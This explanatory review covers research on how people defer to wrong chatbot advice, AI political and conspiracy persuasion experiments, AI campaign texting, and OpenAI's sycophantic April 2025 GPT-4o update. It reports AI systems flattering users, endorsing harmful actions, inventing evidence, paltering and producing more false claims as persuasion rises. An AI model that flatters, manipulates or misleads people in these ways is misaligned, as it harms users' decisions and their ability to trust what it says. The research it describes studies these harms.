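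79.8% overstates how much the chatbot changed people's minds, because its wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the problems wrong. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives a better measure of the effect. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across everyone who could consult the chatbot. If the advice affected only the people who opened the chatbot, their accuracy fell by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528), which is still a large effect.

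The same numbers also show a benefit that the term "surrender" hides. With right and wrong advice equally common, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the problems, 5 points more than people working alone. The break-even reliability p, at which access to the chatbot neither helps nor harms, follows from the three accuracy rates:

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 45.8, so p ≈ 0.36

A chatbot that was right on only 36% of these problems would have left its users about as accurate as people without one, if they had treated it the same way. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is not inherently irrational and can be the best choice where the machine is better. But users' confidence rose by 11.7 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy, and it did not fall significantly among those who happened to receive more wrong answers.

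In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after every problem whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback. Feedback may matter a great deal because it shows people that the chatbot makes mistakes. Participants in the film experiments never received any, and people outside the laboratory often don't either.

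People with more trust in AI were more likely to follow wrong advice, and those who did well on a short reasoning test were less affected by it. People also did worse with a 30-second time limit. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on problems with wrong advice was 20% without the limit and 12% with it.

### Conversational style and verification

A chatbot's conversational style also affects whether people believe its wrong answers. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were testing a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University report, gives as an example the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.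 People found the more conversational version more credible. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that this style weakened the common belief that machines are mechanical and lack human judgment, which would otherwise have made people more cautious.

The experiment also varied whether people could check the answer. Some saw a warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could click it if they wished, and some had no such option. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked, so the warning icon alone did not lower it. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked, but their result is hard to interpret because they may have been the people who already doubted the answer. The experiment measured how credible people found a claim, not what they would do about their health.

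### Advice from several AIs

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested whether consulting more than one AI guards against wrong advice. In the study, 348 people in Japan made predictions, such as whether a person in a US census earned more than $50,000. They gave their own answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time, and then gave a final answer. On the income task, average accuracy was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. Participants were also more accurate with three AIs than with one when predicting whether people on a speed date would want to meet again, but not significantly so when predicting reoffending. Five AIs did not significantly improve accuracy over one in any of the tasks.

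Whether the AIs agreed with each other influenced participants much more than how many AIs there were. When a panel of three was unanimous on the income task and disagreed with a participant, the participant switched 84% of the time, compared with 44% when one of the three dissented. When the panel was wrong, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time if the panel was unanimous, and 60% of the time if it was divided.

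Following a unanimous panel is reasonable if its members make independent mistakes. Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question will all be right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and all wrong 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba chose AIs for their varied predictions. Commercial LLMs often share errors, so agreement among three chatbots is weaker evidence than agreement among the AIs in the study.

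### Application to daily life

The film questions give a poor estimate of how often people receive bad advice, because the researchers chose them to make the model fail. In July 2026 they asked three better-known models the same questions. All three got the question about Monica's car wrong, but ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave acceptable answers to the other five, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered three of them correctly. Someone with one of these models would probably have scored higher on the quiz than someone without AI. The experiments are evidence about what people do when an AI is wrong, but estimating the total harm also requires knowing how often the systems people use are wrong.

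The setting probably encouraged deference too. The survey itself provided the AI, nobody warned participants that it was unreliable, and the basic payment was only 30 pence. A person deciding on an operation has far more reason to check than someone who stands to lose 10 cents. But much of what people look up matters little to them, so the unpaid conditions may be a fair model of casual searches.

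Older research on advice found the opposite, that people usually give too little weight to what others tell them. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review which found that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. The two findings may be compatible. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that how much people discount advice depends on their prior knowledge, their uncertainty, the stakes and how expert the adviser seems. Few people have a prior opinion about Monica's car, so they may discount advice about it less.

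Whether people form their own answer before seeing the advice may also matter. They typically do in the older experiments, and they did in Tsuchiya and Baba's study, where participants who disagreed with a single AI switched to its answer between 33% and 54% of the time, depending on the task. That is well below the 79.8% in Shaw and Nave's experiment, where people could open the chatbot before thinking at all. The tasks differed too much for a clean comparison, but the gap suggests that writing down an answer first may offer some protection. AI summaries at the top of a search page make it harder for people to form their own answer first.

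People can also trust an AI without changing what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants rated advice from ChatGPT-5.5 as much more trustworthy and convincing than advice from another person. Yet average donations were £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. People know how generous they want to be, and the question has no correct answer. ChatGPT and the human advisers also suggested almost the same amounts. People probably defer to AI most on factual questions they know little about, where they are also least able to spot a mistake.

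### Checking as systems become more accurate

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. About 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time. These are self-reports, and people who check only one answer in fifty could still say they check some of the time.

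Checking also becomes less worthwhile as errors become rarer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking every line of a document takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. A full check saves time on average only if the error rate is above 4.5% (27 ÷ 600). The paper tested AI reviewers under these conditions, and in 96% of reviews they checked either everything or nothing. They switched from checking nothing to checking everything at an error rate between 2% and 5%. The arithmetic also applies to people, but the test is not evidence of how they behave.

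Even people who keep checking an AI's work may miss errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare faults, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate. Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed an AI agent's work missed small but important errors. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

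If people check a system's answers less as it becomes more accurate, they can accept either more or fewer wrong answers. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and its users check half of its answers, catching every mistake in that half. They accept a wrong answer 5% of the time. If the error rate falls to 6% and they stop checking, they accept a wrong answer 6% of the time. If it falls to 2%, they accept fewer wrong answers than before, even without checking.

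No experiment described here tested people with a system that was nearly always right, so it is unclear which of these outcomes is more common. A decision to stop checking can make sense for each user and still be bad for users as a whole. Each user weighs the time a check takes against the harm an error would do them, and has little reason to consider that reporting a mistake might spare thousands of other people who received the same answer.

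## Experiments in which AI systems argue about politics

In the film and reasoning experiments, people accepted wrong answers from an AI that had not been told to persuade them. In other experiments, researchers tell LLMs to persuade people, usually about politics. Many political questions have no correct answer, so these studies measure how far opinions move and separately check whether the AI's factual claims are true.

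Most of these experiments follow the same procedure. A participant rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, has a typed conversation with a chatbot that argues for one side, and then rates the statement again. The effect is the difference in average ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

### Model size, training and personal data

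In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with UK adults to find out what makes an LLM persuasive. The experiments covered 19 LLMs and 707 political issues, and had 76,977 participants, though some people may have been counted more than once. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

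Larger models tended to be more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.59 points to its persuasive effect. But post-training, which shapes a model's behavior after its initial training on large amounts of text, could matter more than size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. On the researchers' trend line, a gain that large would otherwise take about 160 times as much computing power. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. Post-training can also have unintended effects, such as GPT-4o's flattery of users after an update a month later.

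The model's instructions also made a difference. A prompt that told it to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a prompt that told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than this basic prompt, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values.

Hackenburg and colleagues then used 56,283 past conversations to train a reward model, which scored possible replies by how much it predicted they would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.32 points to the effect of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. It made a small version of Meta's Llama about as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Laws against manipulation,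 such as the European Union's, may be hard to enforce against people who run small models on their own computers.

Personal data helped much less. The researchers gave some models the participant's first rating and written reasons for it, and in some versions nine more facts, such as age, gender and party. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points across the methods they tried, and no method added more than 1 point.

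For open-source models, a record of which replies had worked increased persuasion about five times as much as facts about the listener did. A company with millions of users could build such a record without knowing who they are. The advantage nearly disappeared with commercial models, where the reward model added only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less, which gives the reward model less to choose from. How the records were used also mattered, since training open-source models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect on persuasion.

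The experiments may also understate the effect of personal data, because a chatbot could learn far more than nine facts about someone over a year of private conversations. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that microtargeting, or tailoring messages to particular people or groups, has worked in various settings and that most scholars think it is persuasive. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored LLM messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The evidence from LLMs so far suggests that personalization has a small effect.

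### The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy

Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. In the comparison of prompts, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.30 points. Hackenburg and colleagues used an LLM with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

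The methods that raised persuasion tended to lower the share of claims that were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Its claims were also accurate less often than those of the August 2024 version, by 12.5 percentage points. The reward model lowered the accuracy of open-source models by 2.2 points. Imitation training, which did not make those models more persuasive, raised their accuracy by 4.9 points.

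The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training at 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In these conversations the AI made an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, it made an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combination therefore produced about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation (22.1 × 0.297), compared with about 0.9 across all conditions (5.6 × 0.16).

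The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, a higher number of inaccurate claims was not associated with more persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The errors probably arise because a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of ones it can state reliably. If so, a developer could reduce the errors without making the model much less persuasive. But a campaign that trains a model only to change minds has little reason to reduce them, since they don't make the model less persuasive.

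### AI systems against expert humans

Early LLMs were less persuasive than people. In tests for the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI found that conversations with its AI shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with humans did. By 2026, AI was more persuasive than people, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations, in which 6,923 people talked by text with an AI or a human without being told which. The first three experiments were about UK policies, and the AI had instructions to argue using information.

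The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the issues for the experiment, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
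| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive. The AI was still more persuasive than they were, by 4.1 points.

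The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Debaters in the first experiment took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The limited AI wrote about 55 words and waited about 92 seconds. The difference between its effect and that of the coached debaters was then 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

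This suggests that the AI's lead came from how much it could write in a given time. If the lead had come from a special insight into how people think, the AI should have kept some of it with short, slow messages, since the kind of model and the kind of people hadn't changed. The limit cut its factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, they found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

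This explanation is incomplete. The limit changed both length and speed, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The number of claims was also not assigned at random, and it may be correlated with other features of a good argument. Even at human speed, the AI matched debaters who had prepared for weeks, probably because it had a broad knowledge of facts and arguments that it could use on any of the ten issues without preparation.

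However, claims did not have to be accurate to persuade people. The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could change how much people donate to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, or to an AI that discussed something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

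The donation result shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers, but the stakes were very low. It is also weak evidence about throughput, because this experiment had no version of the AI limited to human speed. Typing may also have put the canvassers at a disadvantage. In all four experiments, nobody could paste in text, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A real campaign worker with prepared answers might close part of the gap.

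### Candidates in three national elections

Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to change than opinions about single policies. Lin and colleagues tested this in a December 2025 study in *Nature*. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same journal, describes the study's main experiment. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The AI had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts.

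The conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. People who had opposed the candidate moved more than existing supporters did. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the average effect of campaign advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 national elections. In Massachusetts, conversations about a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs shifted opinion by more than 10 points. Voters there had probably heard less about the proposal than about Trump or Harris, so new information could change their views more.

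As in the UK experiments, factual information was among the strongest predictors of persuasion, and arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality. Most of the AI's claims were accurate, but claims supporting right-leaning candidates were less accurate than claims supporting left-leaning ones in all three countries and across different models. Vargiu and Nai suggest that an imbalance in the models' knowledge may be the cause. If so, a model can misinform one side's voters more than the other's without being instructed to.

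A shift of a few points on such a scale is much smaller than a shift of a few per cent in the vote. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 will almost certainly still vote for Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote.

### Conspiracy theories and the effect of a truthfulness instruction

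Conspiracy theories are a better test than political opinions of whether truth gives a persuader an advantage, because both sides of a political argument usually have some true facts to use. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an LLM argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

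| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Change in belief when told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them, and its standard safeguards made little difference. People rated the AI that promoted a theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger. But debunking produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promotion moved 7% that far.

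Telling the model to use only accurate arguments reduced the effect of promotion by about two-thirds but left debunking almost as effective. The share of clearly false claims in the promoting conversations fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Promotion became less effective partly because the model did not argue for the theory at all in about 15% of conversations. In many of these, it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when the model did argue for the theory as instructed, its effect was only 64% of what it had been before.

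The remaining effect shows that true statements can also mislead. For example, a model can mention that a government once ran a secret programme but leave out that the programme was unrelated to the theory in question. Costello and colleagues call this paltering and point out that a fact-checker who looks at one claim at a time would miss it.

False claims did not make the UK chatbots more persuasive. These results probably differ because the topics were different. A model that argues for a higher minimum wage can replace a false claim with a true one, but there are few good true arguments that the moon landing was faked. If so, having to be accurate would make a model much less persuasive only when the facts don't support its case.

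The safeguards of newer models varied widely. The prompts for Claude, Gemini and Grok allowed them to invent evidence, and between 41% and 89% of their claims in favour of the theories were false. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was also allowed to invent evidence but mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points among people whose chatbot was supposed to promote it. So developers can build a capable model that largely refuses to promote falsehoods, but not all of them had done so at the time of the experiment.

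Corrections worked well. After the conversations that promoted a theory, participants learned that the AI had misled them and had a second conversation in which an AI rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. But the correction came immediately and addressed the exact claims each person had just read, and few people who are misled outside an experiment get a correction like this.

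People were also more careful about what they would share than about what they believed. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the proportion who would probably share a post in favour of it by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised that proportion by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. False beliefs from a chatbot may therefore spread less from person to person than the changes in belief suggest.

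### From paid participants to voters

The participants in these experiments were mostly paid members of online survey panels, who may pay more attention to a chatbot than other people would. However, participants in the UK conversations could leave after two turns without losing their fee, and they stayed for seven on average. In the study of US, Canadian and Polish voters, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This could have made them harder to persuade, or more willing to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

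The effects fade, though not completely. In the 2025 UK experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the study of presidential candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their 2026 experiments again after 5 to 10 months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. With this much decay, a single conversation in spring would have little effect on an autumn election. A campaign could instead talk to voters in the last week, or repeatedly, though Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

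If two campaigns reach the same voters with equally good chatbots, much of their influence may cancel out. The conspiracy experiments came closest to a contest between chatbots. In them, a second AI corrected the first and more than reversed its effect, but the second AI was factually correct, and participants knew that the first had misled them. Distrust may also limit how persuasive chatbots are. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that, in conversations about economic misconceptions, ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased.

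The greatest difficulty for a campaign is getting voters to talk to its chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with LLMs and $100 with traditional methods. To test how easily voters could be recruited, the researchers spent $199.74 on Facebook-style advertisements through Meta that invited people to chat with an AI about politics, and got 55 conversations. Including the cost of running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. In their survey experiment, the chatbot's effect on support for an immigration policy was still about 5 percentage points after a month, so one lasting change of mind would cost about $74 (3.68 ÷ 0.05).

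Of the 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering $1 for a conversation, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. If 130 million American adults saw the same offer, the result would be about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. That is a small number nationally, but it could decide a close race if enough of those voters lived in one state.

The cost comparison itself is fragile. Chen and colleagues assumed that video advertisements would be only 1% as effective in real life as in their experiment, which was the lowest of 12 experts' estimates. They assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect. The experts' median estimate for advertisements was 14%, and with that figure an advertisement would cost about $7 per vote instead of $100:

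$0.05 per viewing ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7

Advertisements would then be much cheaper than chatbots. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones may do better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared more recent models with campaign advertisements and concluded that AI can be a powerful alternative. But even if a model is more persuasive, people still have to be exposed to its arguments.

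### Chatbots in the 2026 US campaigns

American campaigns have tried to solve that problem with text messages. In the 2026 race for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court, a group that supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, hired the company Convos to text more than 1 million voters, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Anyone who replied could ask an AI about the election. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that the group chose voters it had identified as undecided, who are probably the easiest to persuade. Taylor won, but she might have won without the texts.

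More campaigns used the method before the midterm elections in November. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes AI agents that can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democratic candidate who used the agents, called himself "personally pretty against AI".

NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* describes companies that train bots to sound like the candidates. The bots also collect information on what each voter wants from a representative, which helps shape the campaign's later messages.

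Texting voters is easy, but a conversation can persuade them only if they reply. Suppose 1% of 1 million recipients replied, which is about the response rate to Chen and colleagues' paid advertisement. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, the texts would gain about 500 votes (1 million × 0.01 × 0.05). Texts may get more replies than advertisements, but many people who reply may only want to know where to vote, or may already support the candidate.

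None of these reports measures an effect on votes. A campaign could measure one by texting a random half of its list and then surveying both halves, including the people who never replied. This would measure the effect of the whole method, whereas the laboratory experiments measure only the effect on people who have a conversation.

General-purpose chatbots don't have the same problem reaching voters, because voters go to them. The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were asking AI for election information, and that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could give more power to the companies that supply it, because those companies can decide which positions their models argue for.

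The persuasion experiments are only a rough guide to the effect of these everyday conversations. In most of them, researchers told the AI to win people over to one side, while someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about an election usually wants information, so the chatbot may shift opinions much less. But it can affect an election without changing anyone's opinion, for example by giving a supporter of either party the wrong deadline for registering to vote.

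## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them much more than the old one. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. Unlike the chatbots in the political experiments, GPT-4o had no instructions to persuade anyone. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what went wrong.

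### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It made no announcement, because it expected the change to be subtle. The new version praised people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, as a quick, partial fix. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

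*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the update, says that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI did not say how many of them talked to the new version, but that version was in general use from Friday to Monday, so the number was probably in the hundreds of millions.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and the group seemed to like it. No test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

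The only warning came from expert testers who had spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. A company can't hold back every release over a warning this vague, but a change to a chatbot's personality is rarely urgent, so OpenAI could have waited until it knew what the testers had noticed.

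### How user ratings can produce flattery

OpenAI updates its models through post-training. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

Such ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people often rate an answer long before they know whether it was good advice. Someone who plans to leave a job to sell candles may give an encouraging reply a thumbs-up months before finding out whether the candles sell. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on such short-term feedback.

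A simplified example shows how a new signal can change which answer wins. Suppose that training scores each answer as follows, where w is the weight on users' approval:

score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Suppose a frank answer has a quality of 0.8 and an approval of 0.6, and a flattering one has a quality of 0.7 and an approval of 0.9. The frank answer scores higher as long as w, the weight on approval, is below 0.25. Developers then test three changes separately, each of which would raise w from 0 to 0.1. Each change looks harmless because the frank answer still scores higher. If they adopt all three, w rises to 0.3 and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.74.

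The April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined changes involving user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seemed to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave its reward signals.

The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. These largely reflect user approval, which the new training signal also rewarded, so a model trained on that signal would tend to do well on the test.

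The release then spread the same fault to all ChatGPT users within about a day. This made the error correlated across users, and asking ChatGPT for a second opinion gave no protection.

This outcome didn't require anyone at OpenAI to want it. The company's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model to change people's opinions, but a reward signal made from ordinary ratings can also do this as a side effect.

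This explanation comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment and has an interest in presenting its mistake as an accident. But independent research makes it more plausible, because sycophancy was already common in AI models before the update strengthened it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found larger models more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred, and that Sharma and colleagues studied the behaviour in five AI assistants.

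### Measuring sycophancy

In the simplest tests of sycophancy, a researcher asks a model a question with a known answer, disagrees with its reply and records whether it changes its answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of medical and mathematical questions that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases. The model changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases, so most of the sycophantic behaviour did not introduce an error. Another test, SYCON Bench, measures how soon a model changes its position when a user keeps pressing it.

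Sycophancy is harder to measure when there is no fact to check. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", it has both contradicted and flattered the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this social sycophancy. The study tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and measured the share of answers that explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

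On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of actions from a list that included lying and forging a signature. These rates count only answers that explicitly took a side, which the typical model gave to only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models had to reply with only a verdict, and random answers would have favored the writer about as often. A stronger test would give a model the same conflict from each person's point of view and check whether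 it agreed with both.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) noted in the preprint that this study used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. ChatGPT was therefore sycophantic before the April update, and it probably remained so after the update was withdrawn.

Newer models are sycophantic too. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models available in September 2026. Each message described a decision and said which way the user was leaning. Averaged over all the messages, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. However, sycophancy had not increased since 2024, though it might have if competition were pushing companies to flatter users more.

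### Effects on users

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people on the effects of social sycophancy. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. The table compares people who received approval with people who received criticism.

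| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral writing style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as from an AI or a person | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of participants who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Participants who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought it came from a person, but it influenced their judgment just as much. Those who received approving replies also rated them higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice.

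These experiments do not show how people would have felt without any advice, because everyone received either approval or criticism. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Criticism may also explain the preference for the approving chatbot, since few people enjoy hearing that their behaviour was morally unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

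Conlon and Schwardmann did include a comparison without advice. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then talked for about three minutes with a chatbot that was either set up to behave like ChatGPT or instructed to be more sycophantic. For the rest, they had no chatbot.

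The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments supporting the user's leaning. Yet it made people with opposite leanings choose more alike. Their average choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot, and the chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the gap to grow.

A flattering adviser can still be informative. If 62% of its arguments favour a user's plan, the other 38% oppose it, and some of those may be new to the user. The chatbot also slightly improved accuracy on problems with a correct answer. But the more sycophantic chatbot, with 77% of its arguments on the user's side, reduced the gap by only 0.03, which was not statistically different from zero, so people ended up roughly where they would have been without advice.

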